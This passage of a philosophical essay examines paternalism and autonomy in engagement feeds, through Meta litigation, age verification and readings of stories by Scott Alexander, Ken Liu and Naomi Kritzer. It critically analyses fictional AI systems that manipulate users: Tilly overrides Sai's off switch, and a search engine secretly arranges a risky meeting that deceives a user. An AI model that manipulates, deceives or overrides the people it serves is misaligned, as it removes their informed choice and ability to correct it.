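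How far users consent to a feed depends on what they know and how freely they can stop. Someone who joined Instagram because Meta had hidden its risks did not agree to run them, so the jury's penalty punished a wrong done to other people, which the harm principle allows. Freedom to stop is harder to judge. Fortune (2026), in an article on the trial four states brought against Meta in August, observes that cigarettes were never designed to learn what each smoker wanted next. If a feed learns to keep a user watching when he is trying to stop, restricting the feed helps him do what he has decided to do. But a 17-year-old who understands her feed and wants to keep it gains no freedom from California's SB 976. If the state restricts her feed for her own good, the restriction is paternalistic and needs Mill's exception for minors.

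Mill thought the law had to tolerate gambling but could not decide whether it should let people run gambling houses. He saw considerable force in the argument that people should choose, wisely or foolishly, without "the arts of persons who stimulate their inclinations for interested purposes of their own". That argument also applies to engagement-based feeds, for adults as well as children.

### The dispute over "addiction"

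The word "addiction" matters here because it implies that people can't easily stop. California put it in the title of its law. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) describes a brief in which the state's attorney general calls personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive". In New Mexico, Anna Lembke, the psychiatrist who directs Stanford's addiction medicine programme, testified to "an explosion" of people seeking help for addiction to digital media. An internal Meta report from 2018 described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like".

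The term "social media addiction" warrants caution because the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, does not list it, and because a word associated with heroin can make a teenager's ordinary enthusiasm look like an illness. Meta's researchers used the term "problematic use". In 2022 they found behaviour associated with it in 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram over one week.

Biedscheid declined to choose between the terms. He wrote that, whatever the label, the design makes it "irresistibly compelling" for many teenagers to start scrolling and very difficult to stop. By Meta's figures, that description would fit fewer than one in five teenagers. A limit can be soft paternalism for those teenagers, because their scrolling is not fully voluntary, but it is hard paternalism for a teenager who knows the risks and can stop at will. A rule for everyone under 18 covers both groups,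 whichever term is used.

### Checking ages

To apply a rule to minors, a platform has to know which users are minors, and this affects adults as well. From 2027, SB 976 will require companies to assess users' ages. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents, but a federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to request personal data from children under 13 or to track them, even to check their age.

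In April, Meta had told the court that it would have to withdraw from New Mexico if ordered to verify ages. Torrez replied that Meta could comply but was unwilling to, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). Biedscheid rejected the state's stricter proposals, partly because they would drive users to other platforms, and adopted Meta's own plan, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must use AI to estimate ages and to search profiles, pictures, posts and comments for signs that someone has given a false age. If it believes that a user is under 18 but cannot tell their exact age, it must treat them as a minor until they prove otherwise.

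Mistakes about users' ages could affect many people. In March 2024, Instagram had about 1.03 million adult users a month in New Mexico and 195,000 aged 13 to 17. If the software misclassified 2% of the adults as minors, about 20,600 people would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's restrictions. If it misclassified 10% of the teenagers as adults, about 19,500 would go without the protections. Meta could reduce either number by changing how readily the software classifies users as minors, but that would raise the other. To reduce both, Meta would probably need more information about every user.

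Some laws aim to stop companies from using children's behavioural records to hold their attention, but the same kind of record helps to estimate a user's age. Asking for identity documents would be more accurate, but it would link people's accounts to their legal names and create files worth stealing. The law professor Peter Ormerod says in PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that companies can check ages while protecting privacy, "but it is not easy".

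Biedscheid thought legislatures should address the problem, since they can bind the whole industry, and mentioned app stores and phone companies as possible sources of age information. If an app store checked a user's age once and told each app only whether that user was an adult, fewer companies would need to see the documents, though the store would still have to check adults to protect children.

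## Stories of systems that serve a company's measure

Judge Davila compared a personalised feed to a mirror of what its users seem to want. Two short stories about companies funded by advertising give reasons to doubt the comparison. In Scott Alexander's *Sort by Controversial* (2018), a program finds statements people will fight over. In Ken Liu's *The Perfect Match* (2012), an assistant called Tilly keeps its user contented and spending money. Neither story is evidence about real feeds. Like the formal models, the stories show what would follow from certain assumptions, but they can also describe the user's experience.

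### A program that predicts arguments

Alexander's narrator works for a small company that helps advertisers get clicks. The company trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to predict how many votes a post will get on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down. Controversy also attracts clicks, so a programmer called Shiri trains a version to predict how controversial a post will be. In the story, such a network can also run in reverse and write the statements it predicts will be most controversial.

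Reddit really does let users sort posts by controversy. The narrator says the site multiplies the total number of votes by their balance, meaning the votes on the smaller side divided by the votes on the larger. The real formula, which users of the Effective Altruism Forum discuss in *getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, raises the total to the power of the balance and gives a post with no downvotes a score of zero.

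| Votes up / down | Story's formula | Reddit's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| 70 / 30 | 42.9 | 7.2 |
| 50 / 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 / 5 | 10 | 10 |

Reddit's formula favours even splits so strongly that a statement dividing ten voters five to five outranks one dividing a hundred voters 70 to 30. Both formulas count only votes, so they leave out whether the statement is true, whether the subject matters, and whether the voters still speak to each other afterwards. A disagreement about making tea gets the same score as one that ends friendships if the vote counts are the same.

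Shiri tries the network on the company's own forum, and it produces a statement about how to design the company's software. She thinks the statement is obviously true and the narrator thinks it is obviously false, so both assume there is a bug. Two senior programmers, Blake and David, disagree about it too. All four go to the founder, Brad, who fires Shiri and David after five hours of shouting. The others remember only then that they had asked the network for a statement that people would disagree about. Shiri and David sue, Brad goes to jail for trying to beat David up, and the company closes.

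### Harm that nobody planned

Nobody wanted that fight. Brad wanted clicks, Shiri wanted a program that worked, and the network only computed a score. The damage came from searching for the highest score on a measure that leaves out what a disagreement does to people. This is another case of Goodhart's law. Among the posts people ordinarily write, a controversial one may well be interesting, but the most controversial statement a powerful search can find is more likely to be one people cannot stop fighting about.

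The remaining programmers begin to treat it as a weapon only later, once they see what they have. They name it Shiri's Scissor and try to sell it to the Pentagon. To impress a sceptical colonel, they use it on a forum about Mozambique. They do this without changing the network or its objective, so an inspector who read the code could not have told the advertising tool from the weapon.

When the narrator rebuilds Shiri's list of the hundred most divisive statements about America, several match real controversies. One is about Colin Kaepernick, the football player who refused to stand for the national anthem in 2016, a year before the company built its program. The narrator concludes that somebody else has a Scissor and is using it on the country. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Sort By Controversial* (2019), a discussion of the story, suggests instead that the network repeated old arguments because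 the narrator had trained it on an archive of them. That does not explain the statement he remembers from 2017 about a Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault, a case that arose only in 2018. But the narrator also mentions, and dismisses, the possibility that many things happen in a big country and the divisive ones get magnified. A feed that rewards replies could magnify them. According to Nikita Bier, X's reply predictor promoted ragebait, although it was designed only to estimate who would reply.

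Other readers on MetaFilter objected that people have reasons for disagreeing. Americans were already divided over what Kaepernick was protesting, and he became a symbol of that division. This is a good objection to the idea that a sentence can create hatred from nothing, but a weaker one to the worry about feeds, because a system that shows people the most contentious subject every morning can make them fight more often without having caused the division.

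One reader added that in 1863 the claim that black people should be slaves would have counted as a scissor statement. Some fights are worth having, and a feed that minimised controversy would have hidden that one. So a company could not fix the Scissor's objective by minimising controversy instead of maximising it.

### What Tilly chooses for Sai

In Liu's story, Centillion, the search and advertising giant that makes Tilly, filters out upsetting news because people who are upset do not buy what its advertisers sell. The company in Alexander's story also makes its money from advertising, but its program produces rage instead of calm. Whether a commercial system angers or soothes people depends on which of the two raises the measure it optimises.

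Sai, a paralegal in California, wakes to a Vivaldi concerto that Tilly has picked. He wants coffee, but Tilly recommends a new smoothie shop and offers a coupon. He gives in happily, because Tilly always knows best. On his way out he meets his neighbour Jenny, who wears ski goggles and a scarf to hide from his door camera. She shouts that Tilly tells him what to think and asks whether he even knows what he wants any more, but he decides she is a freak.

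That evening Tilly sends Sai on a date with Ellen, who likes the same books, films and music as he does. The date goes smoothly and is a little boring. When the conversation lulls, Tilly suggests a Japanese dessert through his earpiece, and he notices a sudden craving for something sweet. He remembers Jenny's question and can't tell whether Tilly discovered the craving or caused it, and he turns the assistant off. Ellen is shocked and soon goes home.

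Jenny sees online that Sai has turned Tilly off and invites him in to argue. Sai says that everything Tilly suggests has been scientifically shown to fit his taste profile. He sees nothing wrong with advertisers paying to reach him, since he would otherwise never hear of thousands of products that would suit him. Jenny answers that he buys, reads and dates what Centillion picks, and no longer knows who he is. Both of them expect him to be satisfied, but he takes this as proof that Tilly works and she takes it as a symptom, so his satisfaction cannot settle the argument. She does better when she turns to his behaviour, because he has no answer when she asks why he switched Tilly off if life with it is so wonderful.

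Alex Livingston's essay in Reactor, *OK, Google* (2016), picks out a revealing detail about the assistant, Tilly, which always has a coupon. Tilly offers coupons for the smoothie, the flowers, the dessert and, after the date, a kickboxing session. When Sai says he would rather save his money, Tilly replies that his savings are on target and that he will regret not making the most of his youth. The reply sounds paternalistic, but if the company's real aim is to sell kickboxing, it does not meet Dworkin's condition about motive. A user who hears only the advice cannot tell whether it is meant to benefit him or to make a sale.

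Jenny then drives him to a neighbourhood of potholes and abandoned houses. Centillion had noticed that some people preferred to live among their own race, and had begun ranking property listings by the race of the person searching. It hid no listings, but pushed some far down. Jenny says the company would say that it only reflected what its users wanted.

An invented example shows the flaw in that defence. Suppose 100 buyers of one race are choosing between two areas. Thirty want to live in area A, where most people share their race, and 70 do not mind. If the listings are mixed, the 70 divide about evenly, and 65 of the 100 end up in area A. If Centillion ranks area A first for all of them, and the 70 take the first house that suits them, all 100 end up there. Every buyer is content with their house, but the areas are far more segregated than the buyers' preferences required. The next buyers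 choose between areas that the ranking has already changed. The people left in the run-down part of town had no say, and the buyers' clicks do not measure their losses.

### Wanting what is on offer

The best-known analysis of Sai's predicament is the philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after Aesop's fable. A fox cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. Elster calls this an adaptive preference because the fox's desires have adjusted to what he can get. This happens without the fox being aware of it, unlike the case of a Buddhist who deliberately trains himself to want less.

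Adaptive preferences are a problem for any theory on which people are well off when they get what they want. If desires always adjusted to the available options, every arrangement would satisfy people equally well, and the theory could not recommend one over another. Suppose Tilly plays Sai jazz for a year and he comes to rate it nine out of ten, but would have rated opera just as highly after a year of opera. His rating then shows how well he adapts, but is little evidence of how well Tilly chose. This is why the experiments on preference shift compare people who have had different feeds.

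Not all of Sai's preferences fit this pattern. He could have made coffee and still wanted it when he agreed to the smoothie, so he deferred to Tilly without changing his mind. Tilly may have given him a desire for the dessert, whereas the fox loses a desire. The house listings and the news are closer to the fable. A house on the fortieth page of results is nearly as far out of reach as the grapes, and a reader who never sees a certain kind of news may stop missing it.

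Adapting can make people better off, as when someone who cannot afford to leave a small town comes to love it. The fox troubles Elster because it takes no part in changing what it wants. If Sai had asked Tilly to teach him to like opera, he would have been closer to the Buddhist.

### Is Sai free if he approves?

A defender of Tilly can point out that Sai approves of the arrangement. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin built theories of autonomy, or self-government, on this kind of approval, starting from people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want that desire not to move him. If he takes the drug anyway, he is doing what he wants but is not governing himself. Whittingham, in a thesis critical of such theories, summarises Frankfurt's 1971 account as the view that an action is autonomous when it conforms to the person's higher-order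 volitions, meaning their wishes about which desires should move them.

By this standard, Sai looks free on the first morning. He likes the smoothie and likes being someone who takes Tilly's advice, which he has defended many times to people like Jenny. Unlike the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who watches videos that their reflective self regrets, Sai approves of Tilly's advice on reflection.

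But Tilly helped to produce Sai's approval. All of his news comes through Centillion, so he has never read about what the company did to the city, and when he defends the company he recites its motto. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* discusses a similar case, in which a woman has grown up believing that women should be subordinate to men. When she reflects, she approves of her submissive role and of the character traits that help her to fill it. Her desires and her judgement agree, but both come from the upbringing that is in question. She could examine the values she judges by, but she would have to use further values, which would need examining too.

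*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides the answers to this regress into two groups. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, look at how a person's attitudes fit together. Procedural accounts, which include Dworkin's and John Christman's, look at how the person came to hold them or could revise them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt appealed in his later work to an attitude of "satisfaction". A person who is satisfied with a desire does not need a further desire to approve of it, so the regress stops. But Tilly is best at producing satisfaction, so this answer is weakest where Sai's freedom most needs protection.

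Christman would ask whether Sai would have resisted the influence if he had been paying attention to it. This test works well for Sai, who objects as soon as he sees how Centillion operates, but less well for Alexander's narrator. The narrator knows that a program produced the statement he is raging about and can describe step by step how such a statement takes hold of a person, yet he has come to think that compassion for the people who disagree with him would be a mistake. Christman's test also requires that nothing is interfering with reflection, so he can answer that the rage has damaged the narrator's ability to reflect. Somebody then has to judge which influences count as interference, and the narrator would say that his critics cannot see clearly.

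Dworkin's later view is more useful here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires that people be able to change their preferences on reflection and put them into effect, and no longer that they identify with their desires. Sai meets the first condition when he reconsiders after the date and turns his phone off. But the next morning Tilly wakes him with Miles Davis and explains that Centillion has added an override because most users would want one. Sai's new preference has had no effect. The override was also there on the first morning, so by Dworkin's later test Sai was already less free than he felt, and a survey of his satisfaction would not have shown this.

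### Tilly, parents, friends and advertisers

Still, all tastes have causes. Sai would have had a favourite breakfast without Tilly, and his parents or friends would have influenced it. If a desire is only one's own when nobody else produced it, then nobody has desires of their own.

Liu builds this objection into the plot. Sai falls in love with Jenny and agrees to help her group destroy Tilly with a virus that corrupts its records of users. It later emerges that Jenny moved in next door a week after Centillion hired Sai's law firm, because she needed someone to carry the virus in. The firm's five other paralegals also got new neighbours that week. Centillion's founder, Christian Rinn, tells Sai that Jenny manipulated him just as she accuses the company of doing. If Sai's loyalty to Tilly was not really his because Centillion cultivated it, then neither was his rebellion, which Jenny cultivated.

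So Tilly must differ from other influences in the kind of influence it has. A difference in aim does not seem to be enough. Good parents want their child to manage without them eventually, while Tilly warns Sai that its help gets worse whenever he keeps something back. But plenty of advertising has the same aim as Tilly, and most people do not think a poster for smoothies threatens anyone's autonomy.

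Unlike a poster, Tilly chooses what Sai reads, arranges his evening with someone who also trusts Tilly, and switches itself back on after being covered up. If a friend always recommends expensive restaurants, another friend may mention that the first gets a commission, but Sai's influences all come from Tilly. Tilly also supplies the information Sai would use to judge it. That seems to be the most important difference, and it also explains why Dworkin's test gives the right answer, because a person can hardly revise a preference in the light of facts that the influence keeps from them.

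Parents of young children have almost this kind of control, and a family that picked a child's friends and kept out every outside book until adulthood would have it. People worry about such upbringings for much the same reasons. Most children, though, eventually hear from teachers and other families that their parents are wrong about something.

Jenny falls somewhere in between. She hid why she had moved in, which was a serious deception, and Sai lets go of her hand when he hears about it. But she also showed him documents and took him to see the neighbourhood, and he could have gone home. Her influence gave him more evidence to judge by, even though it served her own plan.

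### Rinn's defence

Rinn has caught Sai and Jenny through Sai's phone, which Jenny had sealed in a shielded pouch and dropped on her desk, where it still picked up the vibrations of her typing. Rinn denies little. He says that Centillion brings out only the darkness that was already in people, and that it has also caught murderers and toppled dictators. His best argument is that no search engine can be neutral. A search for a political candidate has to put something first, whether it is the candidate's own site or a critic's. To rank what matters to a person, the company must know all about that person, and Rinn says that this is indistinguishable from manipulation.

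Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria shows that options must be presented in some order, but the rest of the argument does not follow. A search engine could rank results by a rule that users can read and change, or ask users what matters to them. To rank results, a company does not need to record people's conversations through their windows, as Centillion does to Jenny.

Rinn also asks Sai for his mother's phone number and yesterday's news, and Sai can't answer without Tilly. Rinn concludes that people have become cyborgs, with part of their minds in Centillion's computers. This dependence is a good reason not to wipe the computers overnight, which would have hurt billions of people who had never agreed to Jenny's plan, but it does little to justify leaving Rinn in charge of the computers. People rely on Tilly partly because they have been using it, so their reliance can't show that they were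 right to start.

Then he offers them jobs. He says any replacement for Centillion would be worse, and people who can see Tilly's flaws could make it "better, more compelling". He treats the two words as synonyms, and this kind of company generally makes the same mistake with its measures. Tilly would be more compelling, but not better, if Sai never thought of switching it off. He warns that if they refuse and go public, Centillion will make sure nobody finds what they write.

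Rinn calls all this inevitable, and a reviewer at SFF Remembrance agrees, because nobody can undo technological change. In an *Author Spotlight* interview that Lightspeed published with the story, Liu says he would not call any technological trend inevitable, because history is full of supposedly inevitable paths that people did not take. He does think that dependence on technology has been growing since the first stone tools. But Sai and Jenny's failure shows only that two saboteurs could not bring down Centillion. They did not try other remedies, such as passing a law or building an assistant with a working off switch.

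Liu expects that many people would find a Tilly valuable, but he fears "those who hold the keys to the databases", especially when data collection only appears voluntary. *Nobody here but us coders* (2022), a critical reading of the story, argues that this puts too much blame on people. It suggests that the advertising business shapes Centillion's staff at least as much as they shape Tilly, and that Tilly probably evolved into whatever customers responded to.

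Alexander's story supports the critic, since nobody at the advertising company had a plan when the trouble started. Jenny partly agrees when she calls Centillion an algorithm that has got out of hand. But somebody at Centillion had to decide to add the override, and Rinn threatens to bury what Sai and Jenny write. A kinder chairman could easily reverse both decisions, but he would find it much harder to give up the coupons, because they pay for everything else.

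### What the stories take for granted

*Sort by Controversial* assumes that some statements, called scissor statements, split any group down the middle whatever its history, and that a program can find them by studying votes. A reader on MetaFilter suggested that a real scissor statement would have to be a political version of the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold, but could not imagine one. When somebody asked ChatGPT for scissor statements, commenters on *real life sort by controversial* saw little difference between the results and the usual noise of political Twitter. They also noted that the story's statements work differently, because each reader finds them too obvious to be controversial. This one informal test does not rule out better attempts. Real feeds do something more modest, choosing the most provocative of the posts that people have already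 written.

*The Perfect Match* assumes a company with no serious rivals and one personality that suits everyone. *Nobody here but us coders* questions both assumptions and calls monopoly "a convenient simplification". Tilly's predictions are also far better than those of a real feed, where users ignore most suggestions. A woman interviewed for The Politic's *Algorithmic Love* questions whether there is a single best match to predict, because many different pairings might make a person equally happy.

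Liu seems to share that doubt. Tilly's perfect match bores Sai, and he falls for a woman who never thought he was her type. But Sai can depend on Tilly without its choices being the best, as long as they are pleasant and he has stopped looking at others. At the end of the story, he asks for Sinatra's "My Way" as his wake-up song, and Tilly offers to take it into account in future recommendations.

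## Naomi Kritzer's stories of software that helps people unasked

Tilly's advice came with coupons, but the software in two stories by the American science fiction writer Naomi Kritzer steers people's lives only because it wants them to be happy. Both stories appeared in the magazine Clarkesworld and won the Hugo Award for best short story. In the first, nobody knows the software is helping. In the second, people install it and agree to follow its instructions without knowing who made it or why.

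### A search engine that likes cats

The narrator of *Cat Pictures Please* (2015) is a search engine that has become conscious without its makers noticing. It knows its users' addresses, hair colour and taste in pornography, and wants to use this knowledge for good. It loves cat pictures and chooses people to help from among those who post them. Writing Atlas summarises the plot in detail.

It begins by looking for a moral code. It consults those of several religions, but finds that they mostly address beings with bodies and that people don't really follow them. It takes more inspiration from Bruce Sterling's story *Maneki Neko* (1998, later reprinted in Lightspeed), in which a computer network directs people to do each other favours.

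The search engine's first subject, Stacy, is depressed and hates her badly paid job. It shows her more job advertisements. When she uploads her CV to a jobs site, the search engine makes sure the right employers see it, and she finds a well-paid job she enjoys. She ignores its advertisements for mental health services, so it targets her best friend with them instead, and Stacy decides to look for a therapist.

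Bob is a married pastor who preaches against homosexuality, looks at gay pornography and seeks out men through Craigslist ads. The search engine shows him articles about coming out to a wife and being gay and Christian, with little visible effect. It then tries to arrange a meeting with a man who will recognise him and might encourage him to come out. It can't see what happens when Bob meets people, so it grows impatient and moves on.

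Bethany can't find full-time work and lives with a sister who wants her to leave. She, too, ignores the advertisements for mental health services. After a boyfriend breaks up with her, she goes on a shopping spree, gets into debt and sets up an online fundraiser. The search engine helps her raise $300, but she spends it on shoes that hurt her feet instead of paying her credit card bill. King's *Kindness Constructed in Technology* quotes the exasperated search engine: "If she would just let me run her life for a week". The search engine resolves to stop helping people.

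A few months later it discovers that Bob did meet someone who recognised him, and has come out. His wife has left him, and he has moved with his cat to Iowa, where he volunteers in a homeless shelter and is dating a Lutheran. Encouraged, the search engine sets up a dating site that requires users to submit cat pictures.

### Whether a job advertisement interferes with anyone

By Dworkin's definition, the search engine acts paternalistically if it interferes with people, lacks their consent, and acts only for their good. King thinks its motives are partly selfish, because it asks for cat pictures in return. If it helped people only to get pictures, it would be trading with them. But Stacy and Bob were already posting pictures, so the cats seem to explain whom it chooses to help more than why it helps. Whether it interferes with people and whether they consent vary from case to case.

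| What the search engine does | Does it interfere? | Does the person consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows Stacy job advertisements | Hardly | No, but she can ignore them |
| Gets employers to see Stacy's CV | No | More or less, since she uploaded it for employers |
| Targets Stacy's friend | Doubtful | No, and neither woman knows |
| Shows Bob articles about coming out | Hardly | No, but he can ignore them |
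| Arranges for someone to recognise Bob | Yes | No, and he would probably refuse |
| Promotes Bethany's fundraiser | No | Yes, since she asked for donations |

A job advertisement gives Stacy an option without taking one away. She can consider it or ignore it, as she ignores the therapy advertisements, and the search engine would have shown her some advertisement anyway. Even if interference with her decision-making counts too, as *Internal and External Paternalism* holds, it matters whether the advertisement informs her decision or distorts it. The search engine would be interfering if it hid every article about making the best of a dull job, or showed her so many vacancies that she thought everyone was changing jobs.

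In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin discusses a borderline case of paternalism in which a father who distrusts one child's financial sense leaves the money to another child, to use in the first one's interests. This does not seem to interfere with the first child's liberty, since that child had no legal claim to the money. The search engine let Bethany decide what to do with her donors' money, and she made a bad decision. It could have imitated the father by getting the donors to pay the credit card company directly. She would have owed $300 less, and it would have been hard to say that anyone had taken a choice from her.

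Dworkin also separates interfering with how people pursue their aims from interfering with the aims themselves. Bethany was in debt and asking for help, so making sure the money paid her bill would have served her own aim. Bob's case is harder because it depends on whether he believes his own sermons. If he does, the search engine is trying to replace his values with better ones, but if he is only afraid of what people will think, it is helping him live by values he already has.

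The AI judges what Bob really wants by what he does rather than what he says, as engagement-based feeds do. With Bethany, it does the reverse, treating her shopping as a mistake. Most readers would probably agree with it both times. But this means that it first decides what would be good for each person and then believes whatever evidence supports that, rather than following a rule about which evidence shows what people want.

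### Help that nobody knows about

Bob's meeting is the clearest case of paternalism in the story, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of voluntary choice helps explain what is wrong with it. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Feinberg argues that a state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it has to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of lecture notes, lists what can make a choice nonvoluntary for Feinberg: misinformation, neurosis, clouded judgment, and a risk so unreasonable that others can presume the person isn't choosing freely. The state may check whether the choice is the person's own, but it must not judge whether the choice is wise.

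The articles about coming out fit this account well, because they give Bob information and leave the choice to him. The meeting does not fit it well, because Bob thinks he is going to meet a stranger who won't know him, and would very likely stay at home if he knew otherwise. His choice may have been voluntary before the search engine got involved, but now he is acting on a false belief that it arranged for him to have. Secret help can therefore make a choice involuntary, which is the condition that Feinberg thinks justifies interference.

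Feinberg's list is also easy to apply too broadly. Pope, in a study of hard paternalism, argues that Feinberg himself extended soft paternalism to cover interference that is actually hard paternalism. Bethany bought her shoes after a painful break-up, so one could blame the purchase on clouded judgment. But one could say the same of almost any purchase that someone regrets, and the search engine could then control her life indefinitely in the name of soft paternalism.

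Some secret help seems harmless, as when a friend quietly recommends someone for a job, and the search engine's help with Stacy's CV is similar. But secrecy has a drawback even when the result is good, because people can't refuse or correct help they don't know about. If Stacy had known, she might have said she would rather have a new roommate than a new job. Her friend might also have liked to know why she was suddenly thinking about therapy.

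*Maneki Neko* shows how secrecy can also make people do harm. Tsuyoshi, who lives in Tokyo, does the favours his pocket computer requests. It tells him to buy an extra coffee for a man in despair on a park bench, and the coffee turns out to be the man's favourite kind. Later it has him buy aftershave for a tourist, whose own device gets the tourist to pour it into a hotel ventilation grate. The fumes disable a bodyguard who is violently allergic to the scent and is protecting Louise Hashimoto, an American prosecutor who had seized some of the network's machines. Since the seizure, strangers have made her life miserable with acts too small to prove in court, such as leaving chewing gum on her chairs.

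Tsuyoshi tells Louise that he never harms anyone, and he seems to believe it, because he sees only his own step in the plan. Kritzer's search engine copies the network's kindness and shows no sign of its vindictiveness, but it also relies on people who don't know what they are part of.

### Whether success justifies it afterwards

The search engine takes Bob's new life as a reason to keep helping people. But when it arranged the meeting, it could not know how the other man would react. He might have blackmailed Bob or told the congregation. The search engine took a large risk with someone else's life, and the happy result does not show that the risk was reasonable.

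The search engine also judges its own record badly. It had given up on Bob and noticed the change only months later. If the meeting had gone wrong, Bob might have stopped posting cat pictures, and the search engine might never have looked at him again. A helper that hears mainly from people who are doing well will overestimate how well it helps.

If Bob learned the truth and approved, his approval would still count for something. It would count for more than that of a user whose tastes a feed had changed, because Bob was attracted to men before the search engine began trying to help him. But he could forgive only the risk to himself, not the risk to his wife, who had been searching for articles on why a husband might not like sex while the search engine already knew the answer.

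A consequentialist would consider how such meetings could be expected to turn out for many people in Bob's position. Dworkin describes a Kantian view on which good results on average would not justify them, because taking a decision away from an adult, however mistaken the decision, treats the person as a means to their own good.

### Abelique

In *Better Living Through Algorithms* (Kritzer, 2023), the software at least asks before it helps. Linnea, an office worker, installs an app called Abelique because her boss, Keith, is pressing his staff to try it. Setup takes over an hour and includes questionnaires about her sleep, mood, food and goals. She dutifully ticks the productivity goals. The app wipes her answers, tells her that her use of it is private and for her own benefit, and offers her a report to forward to Keith that will make her look like "an obedient little worker bee". She tries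 again and admits that she once wanted to learn to draw.

The next morning a volunteer phones to wake her, an hour before she meant to get up. When she opens Twitter, a message directs her to a discussion board for artists, and then the app tells her to draw a dragon. Soon it is choosing her clothes and her meals. It gets her to take the bus, then sends her to buy drawing materials that cost exactly what she has saved on parking. After two weeks she starts making calls herself, reminding strangers to get up or go to the dentist.

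Abelique directs far more of Linnea's day than the search engine does of Stacy's, but it gives her instructions, which she can recognise and refuse. Stacy sees what looks like an ordinary page of advertisements, so she does not know there is anything to refuse.

After thirty free days, Linnea agrees to pay for Abelique. The app rounds her payments up to the next dollar, keeps small differences, such as the 5 cents on a $3.95 purchase, and puts larger ones into her savings. If the dividing line is 50 cents, 100 purchases with evenly spread prices would earn the app about $12 and add about $37 to her savings. Abelique earns more when its users buy things more often, but its advice about wearing the clothes they already own makes them less likely to buy new ones. It also gives money to users who need it, and pays for one woman's necessities after she quits her job on its instructions.

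Linnea's agreement to pay for the app is better than her agreement to install it. She installed it under pressure from the man who reviews her work, but by the time she pays, she has had a month to find out what it does.

### Tying oneself to the mast

The classic case of consent in advance comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he orders them to let him go. When the song starts, he begs for release, and they tie him tighter. In his 1972 essay, Dworkin thought that the crew could rightly refuse because Ulysses had wanted to guard against changing his mind.

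Feinberg's account suggests why Ulysses's earlier order should override his later pleas. He gave the order calmly and knew what was coming, but the song has clouded his judgment by the time he begs for release. The argument is weaker when the later self has learned something. If a man resolves to go to bed early and then a friend visits from abroad, his wish to stay up doesn't suggest that his judgment is clouded. It is also risky to bind oneself permanently, whereas Ulysses needed the ropes only until the ship had passed the island. Mill thought that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, and Dworkin explains this as restricting someone's freedom now to preserve more of it later.

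Abelique's bedtime call looks like a small version of this. June, Linnea's friend, explains that nobody goes to bed because of a reminder on a screen, so the app arranges for a person to ring. Someone who wants more sleep can agree in the afternoon to a call they will resent at nine. But Abelique doesn't force users to keep to what they agreed. When Linnea later begins to ignore her calls, the app asks less of her.

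The comparison with Ulysses fails for the user who quit her job. Ulysses chose his restraint and the reason for it, whereas people who install Abelique agree to receive instructions without knowing what they will be. This agreement is enough for a recipe or a walk, but few would think it covers an instruction to resign. The woman could have refused that instruction, so her real consent came when she decided to follow it.

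### When the aims are hidden

For most of the story, nobody outside the project knows who runs Abelique. Users on Reddit suggest Apple, the Scientologists, the Chinese government and a mattress company. Linnea's friend Margo, a journalist, finds out that computer scientists at Temple University in Philadelphia built an AI, gave it the goal of making people happier, and watched what happened. The AI began with published research, such as findings that people are happier when they sleep enough and spend time outdoors, then measured how much each intervention helped.

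Linnea had been in an experiment without knowing it. A former graduate student tells Margo that the team always asked which of two good things made people happier, and never whether it could make people unhappy. This makes the experiment less alarming, but researchers are normally expected to tell people that they are being studied, and some users might have refused simply because they did not want to be studied.

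Linnea's ignorance doesn't seem to have undermined her consent completely. She knew what she had to do for Abelique and could see how it affected her life. The hidden aim was also close to the advertised one, since June had described Abelique as an app for better living. Linnea didn't uninstall the app when she learned the truth. On Feinberg's account, misinformation plausibly matters most when the person would have chosen differently without it, and Linnea would probably have made the same choice.

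But her consent was a poor safeguard, because although it was good evidence that she liked the instructions so far, it didn't show that whoever sent them deserved her trust. If the mattress company had been running the app and planned to start selling after a year of good recipes, Linnea would have answered the same questionnaires, enjoyed the same month and clicked the same button.

The story also contains a warning, which Linnea overlooks, that Abelique might one day mislead her for her own good. Managers believe that it makes their staff more productive, while it is telling the staff to go home on time. When bosses turn against it, users can disguise it on their phones, and Linnea makes hers look like a period tracker so that Keith won't examine it. Readers will enjoy this because Keith deserves it, but it shows that the software can mislead one person for another's benefit.

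### What Linnea keeps

Abelique begins to decline when employers circulate a security warning. The privacy concerns are valid, since the app has asked users to film the insides of their closets, but Linnea suspects that the bosses object more to staff going home on time. News stories then portray the users as losers, and new sign-ups stop.

Margo's articles revive interest in the app, but other people then join to recruit customers for pyramid-style sales schemes, and they fill the food discussions with advertisements for meal-replacement shakes. One morning Linnea's wake-up call is a recorded advertisement, and she stops answering. This resembles Goodhart's law. A stranger's call worked because it was a sign that somebody cared whether she got up, which gave advertisers a reason to imitate it. The app's goal has not changed, but the community it relies on has become a place to sell things.

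Linnea stops drawing and watches reality television in the evenings. Then Kristin, a woman she met through the app, texts to suggest painting together. Linnea asks whether the app prompted the text. It didn't, since Kristin hasn't used it for months either. They find other people already painting in the park, and Linnea hands a brush to a woman who has only crayons.

They know each other because, when the app seemed likely to close, it began steering users to meet in person and swap phone numbers. Unlike Tilly, Abelique helped its users manage without it. That is some evidence of good intentions, but it comes too late to help anyone deciding whether to install an app.

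### Hopeful or sinister

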